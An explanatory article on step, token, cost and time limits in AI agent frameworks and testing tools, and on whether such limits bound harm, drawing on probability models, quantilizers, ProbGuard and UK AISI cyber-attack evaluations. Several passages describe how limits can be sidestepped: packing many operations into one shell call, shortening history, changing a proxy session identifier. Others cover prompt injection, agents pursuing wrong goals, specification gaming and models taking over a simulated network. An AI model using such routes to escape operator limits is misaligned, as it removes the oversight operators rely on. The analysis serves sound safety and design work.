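# Limits on how many actions an AI agent may take, and whether they limit harm

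## What does a limit on an agent's actions count?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives an instruction and replies with a request to use outside software, such as a command shell or a web browser. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model replies again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer that contains no further request. The *Agent SDK overview* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that an agent completes a task "by planning its own steps and calling tools".

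The number of passes an agent makes through its loop is not fixed in advance. Answering a question about which files a folder holds may take two or three, while rewriting a program may take dozens. Operators therefore often cap a run's steps, tokens, cost or time. Whether a cap also limits how much damage the agent can do depends first on what it counts, which varies between pieces of software.

A *run* is one execution of an agent, from its starting instruction until it finishes or something stops it. A *step* is one pass of the agent's loop, consisting of one model response and the tool calls it contains. A *tool call* is a single request to outside software, such as one shell command or one web request. Many developers say "turn" where this text says "step", but "turn" can also mean a whole run. OpenAI's *Runner*, a reference page for its agent software, defines a turn as one call to the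 model including any tool calls that follow from it. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide on its developer site, describes a whole run as "one application-level turn".

### One short run, counted several ways

Anthropic's guide to the agent loop describes a run that starts from the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first step, the model calls one shell command, `npm test`, which runs the project's tests and reports three failures. In the second, it reads two files, the code and its tests. In the third, it edits the code and runs `npm test` again, and all three tests pass. In the fourth, it makes no tool calls and writes a sentence saying the bug is fixed.

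That makes four steps and five tool calls. The number of messages is higher and depends on the counting rule. Inspect, a testing program described in the next part, counts each model response and each tool result as one message, so the conversation has ten: the user's prompt, four responses and five results. Anthropic's software emits a separate message for each block of a response and each tool result, plus one at the start and one at the end, for a total of thirteen.

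Limits on money and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) work differently again, because they can count the same text several times. Anthropic's sample program for this kind of job sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose the first prompt holds 1,900 tokens and each later prompt is 500 tokens longer than the last. The four calls then read 1,900, 2,400, 2,900 and 3,400 tokens, or 10,600 in total. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens, the job uses up 11,600 of a token limit, although the conversation never grows beyond 3,650 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with no discount for repeated text, the job would cost $0.0312, which is the illustrative figure the program prints when it finishes.

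If the first prompt holds *a* tokens and each step adds *d*, a run of *n* steps reads *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. On the same assumptions, forty steps read 466,000 input tokens, about 44 times as many as four steps do, so lengthening a run uses up a token limit much faster than a step limit.

How long a run lasts depends partly on how long its tests take, which a step counter does not record. A four-step run that runs the test suite twice may last a minute if the suite takes two seconds, but it lasts more than forty minutes if the suite takes twenty.

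The number matters as well as the unit. Anthropic points out that a limit of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. A limit of three would have allowed the edit and the second test and cut off only the closing sentence, so the user would have received a changed file and an error message instead of a report.

### The limits in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes Inspect, open-source software for running such tests. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six limits that a tester can place on a sample, which is one attempt at one test problem. When an attempt reaches any of these limits, Inspect ends it without an error and scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect.

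The time limit is the simplest. It counts clock time regardless of what the agent is doing, including time spent waiting for a slow approver. Inspect enforces it by cancelling the running code the next time that code pauses to wait for something. UK AISI still suggests a separate timeout on each shell command, so that one command does not use up all the time. Its example sets a three-minute timeout within a fifteen-minute limit.

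The working limit is meant to exclude delays the agent did not cause. It counts clock time minus time spent waiting for a connection to the model, for a retry after a failed request, or for a person or another model to approve a tool call. During these waits, Inspect does not count the time used by background processes in the sandbox (the sealed-off computing environment where an agent's commands run) or by commands that a sandboxed agent runs on its own. UK AISI warns that the total may come out too low for this reason, so an attempt set to ten working minutes might go on for far more than ten. It advises always setting a time limit as well, and its example pairs ten minutes of working time with thirty minutes of clock time. Inspect checks working time only periodically, for instance when the agent next calls the model.

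The message limit counts all the messages currently in the conversation. Inspect checks it before each model call and whenever the list of messages changes. Because the limit measures the conversation's length rather than the amount of work done, an agent that shortened its history by summarising it could presumably run longer under the same limit. If a tester nests one message limit inside another, only the innermost applies.

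The turn limit is the closest to what people usually mean by a step limit. Inspect records one turn for each top-level call to the model, after any retries, and checks the total each time. Calls made only to compress the history are not counted, and the number of tools a response calls does not affect the count.

By default, Inspect's token limit covers all tokens, and Inspect checks it whenever the agent calls the model. A tester can instead limit only output tokens, or write a formula that gives input less weight. For the run on `auth.ts`, using the token numbers assumed above, the count is 11,600 for all tokens, 1,000 for output alone, and 2,060 for output plus a tenth of input.

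Inspect's cost limit converts tokens into dollars with a price list that the tester supplies. It leaves out model calls by approvers, by reviewers of tool results and by certain monitors, so the reported cost of a sample can exceed its limit. A much larger omission is the money an agent spends through its tools, because the limit covers only the price of model usage. If an agent under a $2.00 limit buys a $900 plane ticket, only the cent or so of tokens the model used to request it counts toward the limit.

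None of the six limits counts tool calls, although a developer can write a custom limit that does. None of them measures a call's effects either.

### Defaults in four agent frameworks

Inspect is for testing. Developers who build agents for everyday use mostly rely on a framework, a library that supplies the loop. Four widely used frameworks set their limits in different units and at very different levels.

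| Framework | What the step limit counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model responses, each with its tool calls | 10 |
| Claude Agent SDK | Model responses, each with its tool calls | None |
| LangGraph | Rounds of the scheduler ("super-steps") | 25 (August 2025) |
| Google Agent Development Kit | Calls to the model | 500 |

OpenAI's reference page lists the default limit only as the name of a constant. The value of 10 comes from a copy of the documentation on the third-party site Tessl and may have changed in a later release. When a run goes over the limit, the software raises an error, which the developer can replace with a prepared answer.

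Anthropic sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer does, so by default the loop continues until the model stops calling tools. Its guide says this is fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that open-ended prompts such as "improve this codebase" can run long, and it recommends a budget for agents in production. If a run reaches its turn limit while a new user message is waiting in the queue, the software starts a new count of turns for that message but keeps adding to the same dollar total. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time in that company's agent software, which also apply only if someone sets them.

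Google's *Runtime Configuration* gives a limit of 500 model calls per run, fifty times the OpenAI figure. Setting it to zero or a negative number removes the limit, which Google does not recommend for production.

LangChain's LangGraph limits the number of super-steps an agent may take. It represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are functions, with one node calling the model and another running the tools. LangChain's *Graphs* defines a super-step as a single iteration over the nodes, in which nodes that run in parallel share one super-step and nodes that run in sequence take one each. A simple loop between the model and the tools therefore uses two super-steps per pass, so a limit of 25 allows about a dozen passes. For graphs that reach the default limit in normal use, LangChain's troubleshooting page shows how to raise it, with 1,000 as the example.

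This unit can confuse people who work with it. On LangChain's forum, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished under a limit of 50. According to a reply, the tool calls had fallen into about 16 rounds, each of which counted as one super-step however many calls it held, bringing the run's total to 33 to 35. A later reply to a follow-up question from nirgi gave figures for the effect of adding hooks, which are small functions that run before or after each model call or at the start or end of the run. A limit of 50 allows 25 model calls without hooks, but only 16 with one hook at the start of the run and one before each model call. The agent can do the same things in each step in both cases, but with the hooks the limit stops it after about a third fewer model calls.

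### How much one step can hold

A model can request several tool calls in a single response, and they all belong to the same step. In the third step of the run on `auth.ts`, the model requested an edit and a shell command, and nirgi's run averaged between three and four tool calls per round. Anthropic's software runs read-only calls at the same time and calls that change something one after another, but this doesn't affect the number of steps. TanStack's *maxIterations*, which covers another agent library, warns that the library's limit counts model turns and that one iteration "can still emit many parallel tool calls". Developers who want to limit tool calls have to add a separate check. LangChain offers a component that counts each call, and it would have counted 60 in nirgi's run.

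Counting tool calls does not accurately measure how much an agent does, because one call can do a little work or a lot. The command `npm test` is one call, but it can start a suite that executes thousands of functions, writes temporary files and opens network connections. A shell tool accepts any script, so one call can also run a loop that renames every file in a directory or sends a message to every address in a table. The model's response may be five lines long whether the table has ten rows or ten thousand, and the framework records one request and one result in both cases.

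The number of steps, the calls in each step and the operations in each call multiply. A limit of 25 steps with four calls in each allows 100 tool calls, and if each call runs a script of 10,000 operations, the total is a million. A framework that counts steps still records 25. The operations in each call are limited by the computer's speed, the command's timeout and any restrictions the receiving services impose, none of which are part of the step limit.

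How tightly a step limit restricts what an agent can do depends on its tools. If an agent's only tool looks up one customer record per call, and the framework allows one call per step, then a limit of 25 steps means at most 25 records. The same limit doesn't work this way for an agent with a general-purpose shell, which most coding agents have, because a single command can perform many actions.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

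A developer can set a stated limit by writing "use at most ten tool calls" into the agent's instructions, or an enforced limit by having the program that runs the agent's loop count the calls and stop at ten. Only the enforced limit holds when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

An old demonstration in LangChain's *Cap the max number of iterations*, using a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generation, shows that a prompt can control a model's behaviour without affecting a limit set in software. The prompt was designed to trick the model. It told the model to call a tool named Jester three times and insisted that any message denying the tool's existence was a lie. Without a two-iteration limit, the agent made the calls and finished after 7.41 seconds. With the limit, it stopped after 3.38 seconds with the notice "Agent stopped due to max iterations." Current models may well resist this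 trick, but the counter is independent of the prompt however good the model is.

Stated limits are also less reliable in long runs. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a conversation approaches that size, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A maximum number of steps stated in the first prompt is therefore most likely to be lost in the longest runs. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software sends again with every request. This prevents the loss, but the limit is still only an instruction to the model.

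How firmly a limit is enforced depends on where the counter runs. Inspect has functions that suspend its limits for a section of code. UK AISI specifies that code in the testing process can call the function that suspends the working limit, but agent code in the sandbox cannot. Some operators put the counter further from the agent. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a proxy, a server between the agent and the model provider, that adds up model calls and dollars per session and returns an error for requests past the limit. Even an agent whose own loop has gone wrong then gets no more model responses through that route.

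The proxy tracks each session by an identifier that the caller sends with every request, so a caller that changed the identifier would presumably start again from zero. By default, the counters also expire after an hour. The proxy limits only requests to the model, so if the last permitted response contained an instruction to run a script, the proxy would not stop the agent's program from running it.

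### Checks between actions

Most of these limits apply only at fixed moments, usually just before or just after a call to the model, so a run can exceed them. LiteLLM compares total spending with the budget before each call and adds the price of the call afterwards, so its sample error message reports a spend of $5.0032 against a cap of $5.00. Anthropic's software also can count the cost of a response only when the response arrives. The response that reaches the cap still completes and counts, so spending can exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any subagents (agents that the first agent started) spend before they stop.

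If a program starts a new action only while the total is no more than a limit *L*, the final total can exceed *L* by at most the size of the last action. This is harmless for model calls, because each call can read and write only so many tokens, which caps its price. Tool calls have no such cap unless someone sets one. A script started in the last permitted step may run for hours, and the step limit won't stop it.

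A check between actions can refuse the next action, but it cannot stop one already running. For that, the operator needs a timeout, such as the shell timeout that UK AISI suggests or the timeout for individual tools in OpenAI's Agents SDK, the software that *Running agents* documents. A timeout limits how long an action can run, but not how much it can do in that time. Many deletions take less than a second, so a three-minute timeout would not stop them.

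### Reasons for the limits, and the meaning of harm

The most common reasons for such limits are to control spending and to stop endless loops. UK AISI has in mind models that get "stuck" on a task with no realistic prospect of completing it, and commands that hang. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, the reference entry for the error LangGraph raises at its limit, says the error is meant to prevent infinite loops. LiteLLM presents its budgets as a control on runaway costs. The limits work well for these purposes, and a modest overshoot hardly matters, since the operator who was billed $5.0032 wanted to avoid a bill of thousands of dollars.

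Safety is a less prominent reason for these limits. Anthropic describes the settings for turns and reasoning effort in its sample program as "safety limits", and Google lists its ceiling on model calls among "runtime guardrails". Neither company says what the danger is. The argument for such terms is that an agent that can act fewer times has fewer chances to do damage, and a run that ends early returns control to a person sooner. But the counters described above measure activity in the loop rather than damage in the world.

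From here on, *harm* means loss to users or third parties through what an agent does, such as deleted records, money sent to the wrong account, private data in the wrong hands or a service that stops working. This excludes wasted computation. A large token bill does hurt whoever pays it, but a resource limit caps that bill directly, give or take one response. A run can use all 500 model calls that Google's limit allows rereading one file and do no harm. The four-step repair of `auth.ts` could lock every customer out of a service if the edit is wrong, the tests miss the error and someone deploys the code.

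## When does a limit on steps imply a limit on harm?

A limit on steps can cap total harm if something else limits the harm each action can do. An action here means one operation with its own effect on the world, such as one refund or one deleted file. Suppose an agent may take at most *N* actions in a run, and no action can cause more than *h* dollars of harm. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action, the run can cause at most *N* × *h* dollars of harm.

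The argument assumes that the counter records every action, that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action, and that no action can do more harm than *h*.

A step counter misses actions when one counted step contains many of them, such as running a script that deletes 10,000 files, or when an agent passes work to other agents that the counter does not cover. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each agent in a chain a single budget for damage and proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows as work passes down the chain. The proof depends on each agent inheriting the total already used by the agents above it, and on the software updating that total before each action executes.

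Harms can't simply be added together when one action changes the effect of another. Deleting either a file or its backup does little harm while the other exists. If either deletion alone costs $100 of staff time to repair, *N* × *h* gives $200 for the pair, but together they may destroy the only records a company has. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Actions can also overlap, as when an agent deletes the same file twice, but then the bound is too high and still holds.

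Someone has to enforce *h*. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a ceiling for agents that issue refunds or adjust credit limits, above which the agent needs a person's approval, however confident the model is. The paper also explains that this ceiling is not enough alone, because an agent could make many payments just below it. The bound therefore needs a limit on the number of payments as well as on the size of each.

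### Fifty refunds and one database

An agent that can only issue refunds of up to $100, and can act at most 50 times, can lose at most $5,000. If someone also gives it a database password, and a single command would destroy records worth $2 million, the largest harm per action becomes $2 million. Multiplying that by 50 actions gives a bound of $100 million. Halving the number of actions lowers the bound to $50 million. Taking away the password instead lowers it to $5,000, with all 50 actions still available.

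If there is only one database, the $100 million figure is far above the worst possible harm, because the agent can destroy the database only once. The worst run is then the one command that destroys it and 49 refunds.

| Actions allowed | Database command available? | *N* × *h* | Worst possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 50 | Yes | $100 million | $2,004,900 |
| 25 | Yes | $50 million | $2,002,400 |
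| 1 | Yes | $2 million | $2,000,000 |

Halving the limit lowers the bound by $50 million, but it lowers the most harm the agent could actually do by only $2,500, the total of 25 refunds. For any limit *N* of at least one action, the worst run does at least as much harm as the worst single action.

### Accidents

The worst case overstates the danger from an agent that only makes occasional mistakes. Suppose for now that each step has the same chance *p* of containing a harmful error, independent of the other steps. All *N* steps are then harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one harmful error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.001, this chance is about 4.9% at 50 steps, 9.5% at 100 and 63% at 1,000.

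When *N* × *p* is small, the chance is close to *N* × *p*, so halving the limit roughly halves the chance. In longer runs, halving the limit reduces the chance by less than half. For example, going from 1,000 steps to 500 lowers it from 63% to 39%.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same formula in a model for banks, which multiplies the chance of a harmful action by the severity of the harm and by the "blast radius", meaning the accounts, records or dollars an action can reach. Under the formula, doubling the number of steps at small *p* slightly less than doubles the chance of harm, as the rise from 4.9% to 9.5% shows, though the paper claims that the chance rises more than in proportion. A step limit changes only the chance of a harmful action, not its severity or blast radius.

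The formula requires a value for *p*, which is hard to get. To be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 0.001, an operator would need to see about 3,000 independent steps without a harmful error, under conditions that stay the same. In finance, conditions often change. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that harmful actions are rare, that their frequency shifts, and that attackers work to make past estimates useless.

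### Errors that lead to more errors

Published studies of agents mostly measure task errors, such as a failed edit, and many of these harm nobody. Their error rates therefore cannot be used as *p*, but they do show that errors within a run are far from independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an agent doing software work made a wrong step 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through its screen, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

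If the software figures held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 91% of 50-step runs would contain at least one. With the clustering the study measured, the chance is 78% for a run that begins correctly, because clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs.

For a step limit, the difference between the chance of harm and the amount of harm matters most when a whole run goes wrong from the start. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 5% of runs, every action in those runs does harm, and the other runs are harmless. The chance of a harmful run is 5% whether the limit is one step or 1,000, but a lower limit reduces the number of harmful actions in those runs.

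*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than in proportion to task length. It infers that errors are positively correlated, and states that this correlation makes long tasks exponentially worse than independent errors would. The last claim can't be true in general if the average error rate is fixed, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, *N* × *p*, no matter how the errors depend on each other. A steeper fall suggests that the error rate itself rises as the task goes on, or that longer tasks are harder from the start.

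Whether an agent notices and repairs its mistakes can matter more than how many steps it gets. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a baseline in which every step must be right. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run drops below one half at 69 steps. The paper then adds a model in which an error can contaminate a clean run, and a contaminated run may recover or fail. In its illustration, each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of making a contaminated run fail. With these figures, an agent that never recovers fails within 100 steps in about 89% of runs. Halving the limit lowers that to about 57%. Keeping 100 steps but giving the agent a 50% chance of recovery at each contaminated step lowers it to about 23%.

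### Risk that rises during a run

If later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones, a step limit reduces risk more than the formula predicts, because it removes the most dangerous ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Suppose the chance of a harmful error is 0.0005 at each of the first 50 steps and 0.0015 at each of the next 50. The chance of at least one harmful error over 100 steps is then about 9.5%, the same as with a constant 0.001 per step. Stopping at step 50 lowers it to 2.5%, compared with 4.9% at the constant rate.

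However, the same study found that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through a run and that agents rarely recover from it, so earlier mistakes probably cause part of the later decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage of a run. If most harmful errors come around step 10, lowering a limit from 100 steps to 50 does very little to reduce harm.

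An early error may also stay hidden for a while. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, in which failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late. A limit that ends such a run after the failure begins but before symptoms appear would leave the operator with a damaged result and no sign of the damage.

The risk of failure late in a run is also the hardest to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that only runs that have not yet failed provide information about the risk at the next step. If 1,000 recorded runs had a constant 3% chance of failure per step, about 48 would still be going after 100 steps. An estimate of the 3% risk at the next step would then have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

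### When one loss dominates the total

Average harm is a poor guide when losses are very uneven. Suppose again that 0.1% of steps contain a harmful error, and that 999 of every 1,000 such errors cost $100 while the remaining one costs $2 million. The expected loss from a 50-step run is about $105. The $2 million error accounts for $100 of that, though it happens in only about one run in 20,000.

Halving the limit halves both the expected loss per run and the chance per run of a $2 million loss, but it doesn't make that loss any smaller. An operator who performs 10,000 runs of 50 steps has about a 39% chance of at least one such loss. With runs of 25 steps, the chance falls to about 22%, but it returns to 39% if the operator does twice as many runs to make up for their shorter length.

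Past records can mislead here too. In the other 61% of cases, the operator has seen about 500 accidents costing $100 each and would reasonably conclude that an accident costs $100, but the true average is about $2,100. For this reason, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that banks' methods for operational losses, which model the frequency and size of losses separately, suit agents better than their methods for credit losses, which rely on stable default rates.

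### Harms that take several actions

Some harms require a minimum number of successive actions, *k*. An agent might have to read a password file, log in to a server, turn off automatic backups, delete the existing backups and then delete the database. If each step takes a separate action, *k* is 5, and a limit of four actions rules out the harm. A limit of five or more does not, and the difference between six and 600 matters only if the agent takes actions that the harm doesn't require.

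This is the clearest case in which a small *N* gives real protection, but *k* depends on the agent's tools and on where it starts. An agent with a general-purpose shell can put all five operations into one script, so *k* is 1. If an earlier run has already turned off the backups, *k* is 4. A limit low enough to prevent the harm may also keep the agent from finishing its job, since the short repair of `auth.ts` needed five tool calls.

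If a harm takes *k* actions, the value of a limit above *k* depends on how the agent chooses its actions. When an agent picks at random among 20 possible actions, the chance that five picks in a row match one particular harmful sequence is 1 in 3.2 million. A 50-action run has 46 places where the sequence could begin, so the chance that it appears anywhere is about 1 in 70,000. A limit of 25 actions roughly halves that chance. An agent that intends the harm completes it by its fifth action under either limit.

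The same contrast applies to single actions. An agent that is trying to cause harm can take the most damaging action first, then the next most damaging, and so on. Lowering the limit then prevents the least harmful of these actions. In the refund example, the first action accounts for $2,000,000 of a possible $2,004,900.

An agent can act in this way without malice, for instance when an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page that it reads. Ordinary mistakes also differ from random choices. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may turn off the backups, delete the existing ones and then delete the records, because it believes it is cleaning up. The random model underestimates such errors because the agent is competently pursuing a wrong goal.

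### Limiting how hard an agent selects

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit the harm from a wrong goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper, which was for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its stated goal, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks at random from what remains in proportion to the original probabilities. With *q* = 0.1 it chooses from the top tenth of the probability, and with *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the highest-ranked action.

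Dropping every action outside the top fraction *q* and rescaling the rest makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it is also at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one that nobody has written down.

Suppose a person doing the job would destroy a $2 million database once in 100,000 decisions, for an expected loss of $20 per decision. A 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its expected loss is at most $200 per decision, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most $2,000. A maximizer whose stated goal ranks the destructive command first would issue it every time.

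Drawing ten candidate actions from the base distribution and choosing the best-ranked one gives the same tenfold guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times its base probability.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when the bound holds by dividing what the designer wants into a stated part and an unstated part. If people acting from the base distribution lose at most *k* on average on the unstated part (a different *k* from the one above), and that part can only lower the result, the quantilizer's expected result is at least its stated score minus *k*/*q*. If the unstated part can raise or lower the result without limit, there is no guarantee. People's unstated gains might then offset large unstated losses on average, and the quantilizer could pick actions that bring the losses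 without the gains.

#### What happens over successive choices

The factor of 1/*q* applies to one choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of *N* steps, a sequence of *N* actions can become up to (1/*q*)^*N* times as likely as under the base distribution.

| Successive choices | Largest factor, *q* = 0.5 | Largest factor, *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
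| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 10^50 |

If the base distribution leads to some disaster in one run out of 100,000, the guarantee for *q* = 0.1 rules nothing out after five steps, since it allows a probability of 100%. The risk can actually grow this fast. Suppose a harm occurs only when two successive choices both fall in the top tenth of their rankings. This happens one time in 100 under the base distribution, but every time if an agent quantilizes each choice with *q* = 0.1.

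When harms add up across steps and no choice affects the situation at a later step, the original factor of 1/*q* applies again. For example, an expected loss of $0.40 per step under the base distribution comes to $20 over 50 steps, and to at most $200 with *q* = 0.1. *N* × *h* relies on the same assumption, which the example of the backup and its original violates here too.

A step limit is useful when that assumption fails. To keep the factor for a whole run at 10, an agent that takes 50 steps must use a *q* of about 0.955 at each step, which is close to plain imitation. An agent limited to five steps can use a *q* of 0.63 and so choose considerably better actions under the same guarantee.

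Another option is to treat the whole run as one choice. Carey did this for tasks with many steps by letting the agent choose among policies, which are complete rules for what to do in every situation. The factor is then 1/*q* however long the run is, but the agent needs a base distribution over complete policies and must commit to one before it acts.

His experiments used three small simulated games, each with a stated goal that differs from the real one. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being further to the right, and a system that maximized points stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on the real goal in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) was clearly better in one game, and quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. The game that met the conditions for the guarantee was not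 the one in which quantilizers did best. The games test whether limited selection prevents a system from exploiting a bad score, but none involves anything like an irreversible deletion.

### Estimating the risk from recorded runs

The formula for accidents gives every step the same risk, but the real risk depends on what the agent has already done. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that risk from the agent's current situation. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method describes each moment by whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen, and the ten minutes are up.

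ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software uses the chain to compute the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state. When the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

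A model of this kind can also be used to calculate the chance of harm within a fixed number of remaining steps, which shows what a step limit would achieve. In an invented example, the robot has a 1% chance at each step of leaving a lit stove unattended. Once it has, each further step brings a 20% chance of fire and a 30% chance that the robot comes back. With ten steps left, the chance of a fire is about 3% if the stove is attended and 41% if it isn't. With 50 steps left, the figures are 17% and 50%. Cutting the remaining steps from 50 to ten therefore helps a good deal if the stove is attended but rather little if it isn't, when sending the robot back would be more useful.

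Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Response when predicted risk is too high | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
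| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting removed 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but it also stopped most of the useful work. Per 100 completed tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 68 to 25, a reduction of about 64%. Warnings reduced the figure to 29, and the agent completed more than four times as many tasks as under the strictest setting. Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with other monitoring tools but not with a plain step limit, so the results do not show how much better it does than stopping every run early.

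The estimates are also rough. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task, but their strongest formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000. Even that guarantee only puts the estimate within ten percentage points of the true probability, with 95% confidence, which is far too imprecise for a harm that happens once in 1,000 runs. To account for moves that never appear in the records, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every possible move. A move absent from 184 observations therefore gets a probability of about 0.5%, which reflects this correction more than anything the agent did.

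Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as the main threat to their results, because delayed effects or anything else the yes-or-no facts omit can bias the estimates. Someone must also define the unsafe states in advance. The probabilities come from past runs, so they describe an agent that keeps behaving as it did in those runs, which an agent following an attacker's instructions would not do.

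## How much less can an agent do in a shorter run?

Researchers have run the same agents on the same tasks with low and high limits, and on many tasks the agents achieved less under the low limits. Most of these tests measure useful work, but UK AISI has also tested agents on an attack on a company's network, which would be harmful outside a test.

### A simulated attack

In the test, called The Last Ones, an agent has to take over a simulated corporate network. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 stages and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all. Each stage can take an agent many passes through its loop. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real attack on a well-defended company would be harder.

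UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers runs of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 stages. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 stages in 10 runs and never completed the attack. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

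UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed an attack with an allowance below 30 million tokens. A limit of 25 million would therefore have prevented every complete attack in these tests, but not the partial ones. The average number of completed stages rose as agents used more tokens, and an agent that stops halfway may already control several machines. Some of the results at high allowances rest on few runs. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

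McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached its limit, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

UK AISI also ran shorter hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, while Irregular, a company that runs similar tests, allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve a further 8% or so of the institute's tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

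This pattern means that a generous limit does little to reduce an agent's success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens raises the success rate by the same amount, that amount is about 5.4 percentage points. Halving the limit from 50 to 25 million tokens would then lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%, and lowering it to 15% would take a limit of about 7 million. A spending limit would also have to be low, since UK AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

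The same limit also restricts agents less as models improve. To compare models over time, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months later, under the same limit, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours.

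### Work that a limit barely affects

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI unusually large allowances on five tests outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it received feedback after each answer on how well it had done.

| Test | Usual allowance (tokens) | Larger allowance (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
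| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

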